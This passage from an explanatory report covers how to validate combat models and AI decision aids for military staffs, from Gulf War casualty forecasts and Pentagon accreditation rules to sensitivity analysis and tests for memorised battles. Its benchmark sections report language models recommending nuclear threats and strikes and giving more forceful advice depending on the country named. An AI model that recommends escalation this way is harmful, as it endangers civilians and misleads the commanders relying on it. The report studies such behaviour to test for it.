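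Judging a score of 75 percent also requires a baseline. If attackers won 70 percent of these engagements, always picking the attacker would score 70 percent without any model. Lawrence wanted to run TACWAR on the same engagements and expected it to do no better, but a simple rule of thumb would have been easier to run and might have been harder to beat.

*Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), a report by a National Research Council panel, describes the same problem in weapons testing. Test staffs often built a simulation, ran some field trials and adjusted the simulation until it matched the results, a practice known as "model-test-model". The report warns that a simulation with many adjustable numbers can match a few trials closely and still predict badly in other scenarios. It recommends a further test on scenarios not used in the adjustment.

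### The casualty forecasts for the 1991 Gulf War

A war that has not started is a held-out case for every model, because nobody can tune a model to its result. In the months before the 1991 Gulf War, several analysts published forecasts of American losses, and the press obtained some official ones. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* collects them.

| Forecast | Method | American casualties | Of these, killed |
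|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs and National Security Council, reported September 1990 | Reportedly Defense Department computer models | 20,000–30,000 | Not stated |
| Barry Posen, November | Historical rates from Normandy in 1944 and Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973 | 4,000–10,000 | 1,000 in the lower case |
| Joshua Epstein, December | His Adaptive Dynamic Model | 3,000–16,000 | 1,049–4,136 |
| Central Command's medical staff, December | Not stated | 20,000 | 7,000 |
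| John Mearsheimer, January 1991 | Judgment about the quality of the two armies | Not stated | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Army Personnel Command, mid-February | Not stated | 20,000 in the first five days | Not stated |

About 150 Americans died in combat and fewer than 500 were wounded. The official figure of 20,000 was more than 30 times too high, and the low end of Epstein's range was about five times too high. Of the forecasters in the table, only Mearsheimer, a political scientist who used no combat model, got the figure right.

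These misses do not all count against the models. The early official estimates probably assumed a frontal attack into Kuwait by one Army corps and a Marine force. The commanders later chose to go around the Iraqi defenses with two Army corps and more Marines, after a long air campaign that no public forecaster had expected. A model given the wrong plan can be wrong about the losses even if its equations are sound. After the war, analysts could have separated errors in the assumed plan from errors in the model by entering the actual plan and forces and rerunning the model with nothing else changed.

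The official forecasts also served a different purpose. A medical staff that prepares 500 beds and needs 20,000 will lose patients, which is worse than wasting money on beds it doesn't need. The planners therefore had good reason to prefer a high number, so their figures are poor evidence of what they expected.

One war can still show that a model's stated range was wrong. If Epstein was confident that losses would fall between 3,000 and 16,000, the real figure of roughly 600 is strong evidence against that confidence. Showing that a model is right is much harder with only one war. When several people make forecasts, one of them is likely to come close, and "fewer than 1,000" would have been correct for any number of deaths from zero to 999. Mearsheimer's explanation, that the Iraqi army was far weaker than the American one, deserves more credit than his number because he stated it in advance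 and the fighting supported it, but it would not help anyone forecast a war between evenly matched armies.

The numerical forecasts were also all wrong in the same direction. Independent errors would usually include both overestimates and underestimates, so the forecasters may have shared an assumption, perhaps that Iraqi units would fight about as hard as the armies in the historical data.

### What the Pentagon requires of simulations used in testing

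The Pentagon now prohibits the mistake in the Dupuy Institute's second run. DoDM 5000.102, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers simulations whose results replace live data when the Department of Defense evaluates new weapons and other systems. Nobody may validate such a simulation with data "used to create, fit, or train it." The manual encourages program staff to use live results to improve a simulation, but they then need new results to test the improved version.

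Under the manual's procedure, the accreditation plan comes first and states how much uncertainty is acceptable for the intended use. The validation plan names the measurements that staff will compare, the conditions they will vary, and any conditions they will not vary that could affect the results. Live tests and simulated runs must take place under matching conditions, so if real trucks drove at night in the rain, the simulated ones must do the same.

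Two examples from the National Research Council show how much conditions can affect results. The launch unit of the Javelin antitank missile averaged 482 hours between serious failures in one laboratory test, but only 32 hours when typical soldiers handled it. In a computer simulation, the M1A2 tank outperformed the older M1A1 because the simulation's assumptions let the M1A2 detect and kill more targets. In the field test, the M1A2 was no better, partly because its software was immature.

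Staff must work out beforehand how many trials they need, normally through a power analysis, which calculates the smallest sample that would reliably reveal an error of a given size. They must also report the uncertainty from random error separately from the uncertainty from systematic error. Running more trials reduces random error but does not correct a systematic one, such as a rangefinder that always reads 5 percent too long.

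When no live data exists for a condition, the manual allows weaker evidence, such as expert review, comparison with a more detailed model, or separate tests of a simulation's parts. But it warns that the lack of live data may prevent accreditation for that condition. By that standard, an accreditor could approve an aid for planning supply movements after comparing it with real convoys, but still refuse to approve it for planning movements under fire.

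The manual would not normally apply to an AI aid that a staff uses to rank plans, because the aid's output does not replace test data. The manual's rules are still a good template for such an aid, and the rule about reused data is easy to apply because it already uses the word "train".

An accreditor should also choose carefully what to measure. The Air Force once tested a simulation of a weapon's effect on tanks by checking whether the simulation had marked the parts that the weapon actually damaged as likely to be damaged. It did not check the predictions for undamaged parts. The panel noted that a simulation that predicted damage to every part would have passed. An AI tool that looks for missile launchers could pass a similar test by marking every photograph. If 50 of 1,000 photographs contained a launcher, the tool would find all 50 but raise 950 false alarms.

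### Why famous battles are poor tests of an AI aid

A language model has been trained on text about the Battle of Kursk, probably including many accounts, tables of the losses and arguments about who won. If an accreditor describes the forces on both sides and asks for the outcome, the model may repeat the recorded outcome without using that description. For the same reason, it would forecast the Gulf War better than nearly everyone did in 1990. Machine-learning researchers call this contamination, because the test cases are in the training data.

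Combat modelers had a milder version of the same problem. Researchers have repeatedly fitted equations to the Kursk data, and *Fitting Heterogeneous Lanchester Models on the Kursk Campaign* (2019) introduced more, which separate tank losses caused by tanks from those caused by artillery. Anyone who now proposes an equation for Kursk knows which earlier ones failed there. But a reviewer can see whether somebody fitted a Lanchester equation's few coefficients to Kursk, whereas a language model has billions of parameters, and the vendor may not know which battles it can reproduce from its training data.

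An accreditor can check whether a model has memorized the outcomes of battles by giving it only the date and place of each one, without the forces, terrain or plans its answer should depend on, and asking who won. If it gets 18 of 20 right, those battles can't show that it reasons well about forces. A low score is less informative, because a fuller description might still trigger a memorized answer.

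Unpublished exercises make better cases because most of their records have never been on the internet. Armies record where vehicles went, how long they took and how much fuel they used. An accreditor can give the aid the plan and starting conditions, then compare its estimate with the log. The comparison is stronger for physical quantities such as hours and fuel than for casualties, because umpires or laser equipment decide who has been hit, and the opposing force may have artificial advantages like those at the National Training Center.

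Such records also easily stop being held-out cases. If an officer uploads them to a service that keeps its users' data for training, the next version of the model may be trained on them. Even without training, developers can compromise the records by trying five versions of the standing instructions on the same 20 exercises and keeping the version that scores best. Its score will be too high for the same reason as in Lawrence's second run. The accreditor should keep some exercises back, hide them from the development team, and use them only once.

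The accreditor can also test the aid on events that happen after its training. The accreditor records the aid's forecasts with the date, then waits for the outcomes. The aid might estimate whether a damaged bridge will carry trucks within a week, or which of 30 ships will leave port by Friday. It cannot have been trained on the answers, but if the test takes place after the event, the accreditor still has to make sure that the aid cannot look them up. A newer model may have been trained on reports of those events, so each replacement has to be tested on new ones.

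The accreditor can also disguise cases that may have been in the model's training data by changing the names, dates and units and rotating the map. A tool that bases its answers on the terrain and the forces should give the same answers for the disguised cases. If the aid picks the winner in 18 of 20 famous battles but in only 11 of them once they are disguised, it was probably relying on its training data. A good score on the disguised battles is less conclusive, since the model may still identify Kursk from the number of tanks.

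A bigger change can reveal more. If the accreditor removes the only bridge over a river and the aid still recommends the historical crossing, the recommendation is clearly wrong. The accreditor can use altered cases like this to catch recitation and obvious blunders, but not to measure how often the aid is right, because nobody knows how the battle would have gone without the bridge.

All these methods work best on the parts of an answer that somebody can check no matter which plan the commander chooses, such as the condition of the roads, the position of an enemy battery or the time a march takes.

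### How many cases are enough

Good held-out cases are scarce, so accreditors will be tempted to draw conclusions from a handful. Suppose an aid is right in 14 of 20 cases, or 70 percent. A quick way to find the range of true success rates that fits this result is to add two successes and two failures, which corrects for the small sample:

(14 + 2) ÷ (20 + 4) = 0.667

The standard error is √(0.667 × 0.333 ÷ 24) = 0.096. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95 percent interval of about 48 to 86 percent. The result is therefore consistent with an aid that is no better than a coin toss and with one that is right five times out of six. These 24 cases would neither confirm nor refute a vendor's claim that the aid succeeds 80 percent of the time.

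Without the First World War engagements, the Dupuy Institute's first run covered 53, and the model got about 40 of them (75 percent) right. The same calculation gives an interval of about 62 to 85 percent, so the model very probably did better than a coin toss, but the interval is too wide to show whether it was fairly good or mediocre.

A run without any failures is also easy to overrate. By the same arithmetic behind the 59 clean summaries, a perfect score in 100 trials still allows a failure rate of nearly 3 percent, since a tool that fails 3 percent of the time has a just under 5 percent chance of passing all 100 (0.97^100). If the tool proposes 1,000 targets in a day, up to 30 could be bad. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of the highest failure rate that a perfect score allows.

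Comparing two aids takes more cases than most people expect. If one is right 70 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, an accreditor needs to test each on about 350 cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. A trial with 20 cases each would most likely miss it, and the vendor of the less accurate aid could then report no significant difference.

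Test cases are also often less independent than they look. A hundred photographs from one flight over one stretch of desert share the same light, the same ground and probably the same vehicles, so they may provide only as much evidence as a few independent cases. A test set of 50 photographs, each from a different place, can therefore provide better evidence than 1,000 photographs from one place.

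### Judging Maven by civilian harm in Somalia

Airwars made the most direct public attempt so far to judge a military AI tool by its results. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which Airwars published with The Intercept in November, examines American strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven's software arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. The arrival date comes from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Airwars had tracked reported strikes in Somalia since 2007, so it could compare the two years before and after the software arrived.

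Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the article, reports that Airwars documented 64 strikes attributed to US forces in the earlier period and 153 in the later one. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. Civilians were reported killed or injured in roughly one strike in seven before Maven and in more than one in five afterward.

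Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. The earlier strikes killed an average of at least 0.39 civilians each (25 ÷ 64). At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, and the other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is uncertain, because one in seven of the 64 earlier strikes is only about nine strikes. A gap of this size would appear by chance about one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed.

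Holding the number of strikes constant may also hide part of Maven's effect. Two of the program's goals were to find more targets and to speed up targeting, so the software may have affected both the number of strikes and the choice of targets.

But other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, but the new rules were looser. Officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm per strike, even without AI. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without it.

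Shabibi therefore draws a limited conclusion. Shabibi reports that harm rose after Maven's introduction, acknowledges that other factors contributed, and finds no evidence for its advocates' claim that AI made strikes more accurate or less harmful. This conclusion is fair, but the same data also provide no good evidence that AI made strikes worse.

A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology was critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war. In the quoted reply, the spokesperson did not dispute the figures or offer others. The article contains no response from the Pentagon, and the military's count has been very different from Airwars'. In February 2020, according to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command maintained that more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. By that count,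 there were no civilian casualties before Maven and two after, too few to compare. Because Airwars and the military disagree on the referent, they could not agree on a validation even without the confounding changes.

A single strike can be just as hard to score. In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home, but the military rejected his claim. If the only test were whether the software had found a vehicle, this would count as a success.

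The military could run a much better study than Airwars can. It could log whether AI contributed to each strike, introduce a new tool in some units a few months before others that work under the same rules, and have investigators assess civilian harm without knowing which strikes used the tool. Outsiders now have less information than they did in 2020. Africa Command counts at least 104 strikes in Somalia so far this year (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*), but in 2025 it stopped sharing its casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments.

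## Varying the assumptions to see whether the advice changes

Even without a real outcome to compare with, an accreditor can do a sensitivity analysis, changing what goes into a tool to see whether its advice changes. The inventory of inherited assumptions shows what to change. If an aid recommends the same plan whether armor advances 5 or 20 miles a day, nobody has to settle which of the old tables was right before using it. Someone does have to settle that first if the recommendation switches at some rate in between.

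### Why changing one input at a time can miss the problem

In the usual form of sensitivity analysis, an analyst sets every input to its best estimate, then changes one at a time and records the result, resetting each input before changing the next. This is quick, but it misses changes that matter only in combination.

RAND analysts ran into such a combination in the 1990s. In detailed simulations for a 1996 study, an Army missile that releases self-guided antitank munitions killed about three enemy vehicles per shot. In simulations for a 1998 study, it killed a fifth to a tenth as many. Davis, Bigelow and McEver built a small model to find out why (*Informing and Calibrating a Multiresolution Exploratory Analysis Model with High Resolution Simulation*, 2000). The 1996 study had used open terrain and dense columns of armor, while the 1998 study had more trees, wider spacing between vehicles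 and mostly trucks.

Some of their figures show how changing one assumption at a time can miss the effect of changing two together. Suppose ten armored vehicles, 75 meters apart, drive at 76 kilometers per hour. The munitions can find any vehicle within four kilometers of the aim point unless trees cover it. In open desert, a missile that arrives a minute late still finds the column, which has moved only 1.3 kilometers. In a forest with a clearing one kilometer wide, a missile that arrives on time also finds the column, which is about 700 meters long and fits in the clearing. If the missile arrives a minute late, it finds nothing, because the whole column is back under the trees. An analyst who started from the desert case and changed only the delay, then only the terrain, would conclude that neither matters.

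Paul Davis has long recommended exploratory analysis instead. *Analysis, Analysis Practices, and Implications for Modeling and Simulation* (Davis and Henninger, 2007) defines it as analysis that has no base case, except perhaps for comparison, and varies all the inputs at once across their full ranges. It produces a map of the conditions under which a conclusion holds. When Davis and two colleagues explored their missile model, its effectiveness varied by a factor of about 100 depending on the circumstances. *Analytical Methods for Studies and Experiments on "Transforming the Force"* (1999), an earlier paper by the same three analysts, advises planners who have such a map to care less about the cheapest way to succeed under standard assumptions and more about being confident of success under a wide range of assumptions.

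Testing every combination of ten inputs with five possible values each would take almost 10 million runs. Latin hypercube sampling is a common way to reduce that number. For 100 runs, the analyst divides each input's range into 100 slices and randomly combines slices from different inputs, using each slice in exactly one run. This covers each input's range evenly but can still miss problems that occur only in a small set of input combinations.

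Davis and Henninger wrote that defense offices seldom explored this widely. Their large models were slow and expensive to run, and studies relied on approved scenarios and databases. Many analysts also said their superiors had told them decision-makers wanted best estimates without caveats. Davis and Henninger thought this was unfair to decision-makers, many of whom welcome a discussion of uncertainty if it helps them choose.

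An AI aid is often much easier to explore than a combat model, because a reviewer can put thousands of questions to a language model in a day, but deciding which questions to ask is the harder problem.

### How ten more soldiers can lose a battle

Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991), in *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, a RAND report, showed that a combat model can fail to show which of two forces would do better. Many combat modelers thought their models could do this, though few claimed to predict a war. The journal version, *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), explains that comparing forces requires a monotonic model, one in which adding strength to a side never makes its result worse. In their very simple model, adding strength could make a side's result worse.

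Vinyard (2001) lists the model's rules in *Reducing non-monotonicities in combat models*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis. The battle proceeds in steps, and each side can call for up to five blocks of 300 reinforcements, which arrive 70 steps later.

| Rule | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Losses in each step | Red's strength ÷ 2,048 | Blue's strength ÷ 512 |
| Calls for reinforcements | When Red is at least 4 times as large, or Blue is below 80 percent of its starting strength | When Red is at most 2.5 times as large as Blue, or below 80 percent of its starting strength |
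| Gives up | When Red is at least 10 times as large, or Blue is below 70 percent of its starting strength | When Red is at most 1.5 times as large as Blue, or below 70 percent of its starting strength |

Suppose Blue starts with 350 soldiers and Red with 870, and each side can have only one block of reinforcements on the way at a time. Red is 2.49 times as large as Blue, so it calls for reinforcements immediately and receives them at step 70. Blue then loses soldiers faster. It falls below 80 percent of its starting strength at step 147 and calls for its own reinforcements. Red wins at step 214, when Blue falls below 70 percent and gives up, three steps before Blue's reinforcements would have arrived.

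If Red starts with 880 soldiers instead, it is 2.51 times as large as Blue, just over the limit, so it does not call for reinforcements. Blue loses soldiers more slowly than before and calls for reinforcements at step 174. When its 300 reinforcements arrive at step 244, Blue has 554 soldiers against Red's 737. Red is only 1.33 times as large, so it gives up. The ten extra soldiers made Red lose the battle by delaying its call for reinforcements.

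Vinyard reports that if Blue starts with 450 soldiers, the winner changes back and forth many times as an analyst gradually raises Red's starting strength from 700 to 1,800. If Blue starts with 900, Red begins to win at about 2,800 soldiers and wins with any larger number. An analyst who tested only the second case would think the model behaved sensibly.

To see how widespread the problem was, Vinyard used Latin hypercube sampling to search all 18 of the model's inputs. He produced 144 maps, each varying one pair of inputs, such as the two sides' starting strengths. In 78 of the maps, more strength sometimes led to a worse result.

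Analysts argued for years about the remedy. According to Vinyard, the analyst Cooper showed in 1994 that the reversals disappear if each side counts its reserves before deciding to give up. This is more realistic, since a commander who knows that 300 soldiers are available has less reason to quit. But Dewar and his colleagues had found that larger models could also produce reversals, and a 2000 briefing reported similar behavior in the Army's Vector-in-Command model, even though the model's code and data were correct.

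Adding randomness is another possible remedy, but Lucas (1997) warned in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models* that its effect depends on where modelers put it and how much they add. Vinyard's tests support this. Randomly varying the attrition coefficients reduced the reversals by an average factor of about 10,000 on Vinyard's measure, while some other choices made them about 100 times worse.

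If an analyst compared one run with 870 soldiers and one with 880, the result would suggest sending ten fewer soldiers. A small difference between two runs is not evidence until the analyst has tried neighboring cases, perhaps every tenth number from 800 to 950, with small changes to the other inputs as well. If the winner keeps alternating, the analyst should report that the model cannot show which option is better. Dewar and his co-authors cautioned that such chaos in a model may or may not reflect chaos on a battlefield.

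AI aids can contain the same kind of sharp threshold. An aid instructed to recommend an attack only when the force ratio is at least three to one will reject a plan at 2.99 and accept it at 3.01, even though the estimate of enemy strength used to calculate the ratio may be wrong by a third.

### A weight that decides between two plans

Advice can also depend on an assumption that changes the scores only gradually. Suppose an aid scores each plan with this formula:

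Score = w × objective value − (1 − w) × losses

Plan X has an objective value of 0.80 and losses of 0.30, while Plan Y has an objective value of 0.65 and losses of 0.10. The plans tie when 0.80w − 0.30(1 − w) = 0.65w − 0.10(1 − w). This simplifies to 0.15w = 0.20(1 − w), so w = 0.20 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.57.

If the developers use a weight of 0.6 from an earlier tool, X scores 0.36 and Y scores 0.35, so the aid recommends X. With a weight of 0.55, it would recommend Y. The staff might spend a week checking the estimates of objective value and losses without learning that the recommendation depended on the inherited weight.

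Suppose nobody can justify 0.6, but everyone agrees that w lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and has no reason to favor any value in that range. X then comes first in (0.800 − 0.571) ÷ 0.400, or about 57 percent, of the range. (It is a coincidence that the tie also falls at 0.57.) This is not the probability that X is the better plan, because it depends on the range chosen. With the same two plans and a range of 0.3 to 0.7, X would come first in only 32 percent of it. Since the commander has to choose the weight anyway, the aid could instead show that X comes first if w is above 0.57 and Y comes first if it is below.

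The estimate of X's losses is uncertain too. The table shows which plan leads, and by how much, when both assumptions vary.

| Losses under plan X | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | X by 0.025 | X by 0.050 | X by 0.075 |
| 0.30 | Y by 0.025 | X by 0.010 | X by 0.045 |
| 0.40 | Y by 0.075 | Y by 0.030 | X by 0.015 |

X leads with a weight of 0.7 and losses of 0.30. It still leads if the analyst lowers the weight to 0.6 or raises the losses to 0.40, but Y leads if the analyst does both. A commander who chooses a weight of 0.7 should therefore pick X at any loss estimate in the table, while one who chooses 0.6 has good reason to ask for a better estimate first.

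### Adapting the tests to a language model

A reviewer cannot change most of a language model's assumptions directly, but can change the request and compare the answers.

| Change | Example | What a sound aid's answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request exactly | Ask 20 times | Stay mostly the same; the variation measures the noise |
| Reword it | "Rank these plans" becomes "Which plan should we look at first?" | Stay the same |
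| Reorder the options | Plan C moves to the top of the list | Stay the same |
| Swap the sides' names | India and Pakistan change places | Stay the same, unless a real difference between them explains the change |
| Alter a fact that should not matter | The operation gets a new code name | Stay the same |
| Alter a fact that should matter | The trucks have half as much fuel | Change, if the plan needed the fuel |
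| Replace an inherited value | w goes from 0.6 to 0.5 | Change as the formula predicts |

The fuel test is there because an aid can also pass the others by ignoring most of what it receives.

Repeating the request matters because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Suppose an aid recommends an attack in 12 of 20 runs when one country is asking and in 9 of 20 when another is. The gap is 15 percentage points, but its standard error is about 16 points, so chance could easily explain it. If the same percentages came from 200 runs each, the standard error would be about 5 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The reviewer would still need to test other scenarios, since this result would cover only one.

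Another check is to ask the opposite question. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) uses 79 scenarios with two interchangeable countries. In one, a military aircraft enters a neighbor's airspace and the neighbor shoots it down. The researchers ask which country acted more justifiably, and then which acted less justifiably. A consistent model names one country in answer to the first question and the other in answer to the second. If the model names the same country both times, it is responding to the wording or the order of the names, and the researchers leave that scenario out.

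### What language models did in nuclear crises

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, is the largest recent experiment with these methods. It has 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about crises that could escalate. The researchers varied which country was making the decision and added sentences that increased the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered every prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time.

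In the crisis scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, and the combined rate for threats and use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

A staff that ran each prompt only once could easily have misjudged these models. All five answers agreed on just 43 percent of the crisis prompts, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek had one of the highest nuclear rates, but 78 percent of its nuclear answers came from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear ones. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased DeepSeek's nuclear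 rate by 8.3 percentage points. It increased GPT's and GLM's by about 4 points each and had no significant effect on the other five.

A model's record in crises is also a poor guide to how it answers other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in crises, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. The fixed list of options also had some effect on the answers. When the researchers reran a sample with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met.

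Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, instead had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

The models performed very differently when games had a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a time limit. It rarely used tactical nuclear weapons in the open-ended games but used them in every game with a deadline. Claude, by contrast, won all six of its open-ended games and only two of six with a deadline. These are small numbers, and Payne points out that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. An accreditor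 could isolate the effect of the deadline by running the same scenario with and without one.

Payne's results also show why a reviewer should read the logs. GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war without choosing it. Both times, the game applied an accident rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2's own choices, a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, were still alarming. No model ever chose one of the eight actions that conceded something to the other side, even when losing.

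The language of the prompt can matter as much as a deadline. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) ran the same invented crises in several languages. In two of the scenarios, three Claude models launched nuclear weapons 52 times in English and 5 times in 180 Japanese runs. In one scenario, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 percent of English runs, 13 percent of Japanese runs, and every French and Portuguese run. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and three other models launched in nearly every condition.

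GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, and its results hardly look like those of one model.

| Experiment | Task | GPT-5.2's use of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Answer one question with five options | Less than 2 percent of answers |
| Payne | Play a crisis of up to 40 turns against another model | Tactical weapons in 64 percent of games |
| Touchent | Decide in an invented crisis | 93 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the condition |

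The three figures measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. But an accreditor who saw only the first would form a very different impression of the model from one who saw only the last. Any tendency GPT-5.2 has toward nuclear use depends heavily on the task, so the test has to resemble the task the staff will give it.

The earlier studies that raised concerns tested models that are now obsolete. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations, and most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found models more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) let five models answer in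 their own words and found that the content of their advice, not only its phrasing, varied from run to run. The newer experiments show that models still escalate and contradict themselves, though how much varies greatly between models.

### What happened when researchers changed the country

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark from CSIS and Scale AI, tested seven 2024-generation models on conventional force and diplomacy, using 66,473 questions built from 400 scenarios. In scenarios with only two options, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama model recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia. The pattern held when the researchers kept only scenarios that all five countries shared. The published version, *Critical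 Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026), added DeepSeek V3, which was also among the more escalatory models.

The number of options also changed the results. Gemini 1.5 Pro often chose force when the only alternative was to do nothing, but it mostly chose to threaten force when the researchers added that as a third option. A staff that gives an aid two plans to compare may therefore get more aggressive advice than one that gives it three.

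The nuclear benchmark produced a different order of countries. Models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and about 10 percent when they advised the United States, the lowest rate of the nine. The United States had received some of the most forceful advice in the other benchmark. The two benchmarks used different models and offered different choices, and nobody has tested which difference explains the reversal. Either way, an accreditor cannot assume that a model is generally hawkish or dovish when it advises a particular country and correct for it.

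Jensen and colleagues do not describe the differences between countries in the nuclear benchmark as bias. Countries have different nuclear policies, and a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. A reviewer could separate policy from prejudice by writing the same policy into the scenario for every country. Any remaining difference would be harder to defend.

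Other experiments have come closer to isolating the effect of the name. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to rate identical policies randomly described as supported by the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini rated policies much lower when the supporter was China or Russia, and DeepSeek was the main exception. An officer who asks an aid to assess a proposal's content should know that the supporter's identity can affect the score, even though a human analyst might also trust a proposal less because of who supports it.

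Reviewers should also test with the names of real countries. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compares 5,600 pairs of prompts that describe legally equivalent actions by different countries. All seven models treated countries in tension or conflict more unevenly than fictional or uncontested ones, partly because they more often refused to answer or disputed the question for one side than for the other. A test with invented countries such as Redland could therefore miss this uneven treatment.

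*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) found that simple instructions to be neutral had a limited effect when models were asked about disputed historical events.

Benchmark results can change from one study to the next. In May 2026, before a meeting between President Trump and President Xi, Jensen and his colleague Yasir Atalan published CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*. It described an earlier study of seven models in which DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10 percent of the time, and in which DeepSeek and Qwen were more likely than other models to recommend that countries acquire them. In the benchmark released that August, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, and no two models differed significantly on acquiring nuclear weapons. The August paper also did not attribute escalation to where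 a model was developed, because the Chinese model ERNIE was the least escalatory of the eight. The two studies used different sets of models and may have differed in other ways, but the August benchmark did not reproduce the results behind the warning to Trump and Xi.

### Stable advice can still be wrong

An aid that always recommends attacking would pass all these tests, because no rewording or change of name would alter its advice. An aid relying on the old database entry for the school at Minab would have treated the building as a military target however an officer phrased the request. In the nuclear benchmark, Gemini gave the most consistent answers to the crisis scenarios of any model, and it also chose nuclear use most often.

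The objection is correct, so these tests are much better at exposing a bad aid than at confirming a good one. If renaming an operation changes the recommended plan, at least one of the two recommendations was not based on the plans' merits. If nothing the reviewer tries changes the recommendation, none of the tested assumptions decided it, but a fact shared by every version of the request may still be false. Only a comparison with real outcomes or another look at the building can reveal that.

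A model can also have the wrong structure, so that no setting of its inputs gives the right answer. Davis recommends building rival models for this reason. In 1990, US intelligence was so confident of its view of Saddam Hussein that it discounted an invasion of Kuwait. Davis and a colleague had built alternative models of Saddam's thinking, and one of them fitted both the invasion and his later behavior. They wanted planners to prepare for several ways Saddam might think, and had not tried to identify the correct model in advance.

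An accreditor can do something similar by giving the same request to aids built on different language models. In the nuclear benchmark's crisis scenarios, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models gave significantly different patterns of answers, so the choice of vendor is an assumption worth varying. All eight models advised against acquiring nuclear weapons in at least 99 percent of their answers, but agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. The advice may be good, but the models could also agree because they learned from much of the same text.

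Unstable advice is not always a fault. Plans X and Y were only 0.01 apart at the inherited weight, and two good planners might well disagree about them. As long as the staff saw the answers from all 20 runs, an aid that recommended X in 11 of them would give them a more accurate picture of the choice than one that recommended X every time.

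## Testing the tool with the people who will use it

Showing a staff the answers from 20 runs helps only if officers look at them, and testing the software alone cannot show whether they will. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should make them doubt it. Accreditors of combat models seldom tested for it because analysts usually stood between the model and the decision-maker, which is often not the case with an AI aid.

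A more accurate aid can lead to worse decisions. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, cite a review that found people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose one aid is right 90 percent of the time and its users catch 60 percent of its mistakes, so they act on a mistake in 4 percent of cases. A second aid is right 95 percent of the time, but its users have come to trust it and catch only 10 percent of its mistakes, so they act on a mistake in 4.5 percent of cases.

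People also reject good advice. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

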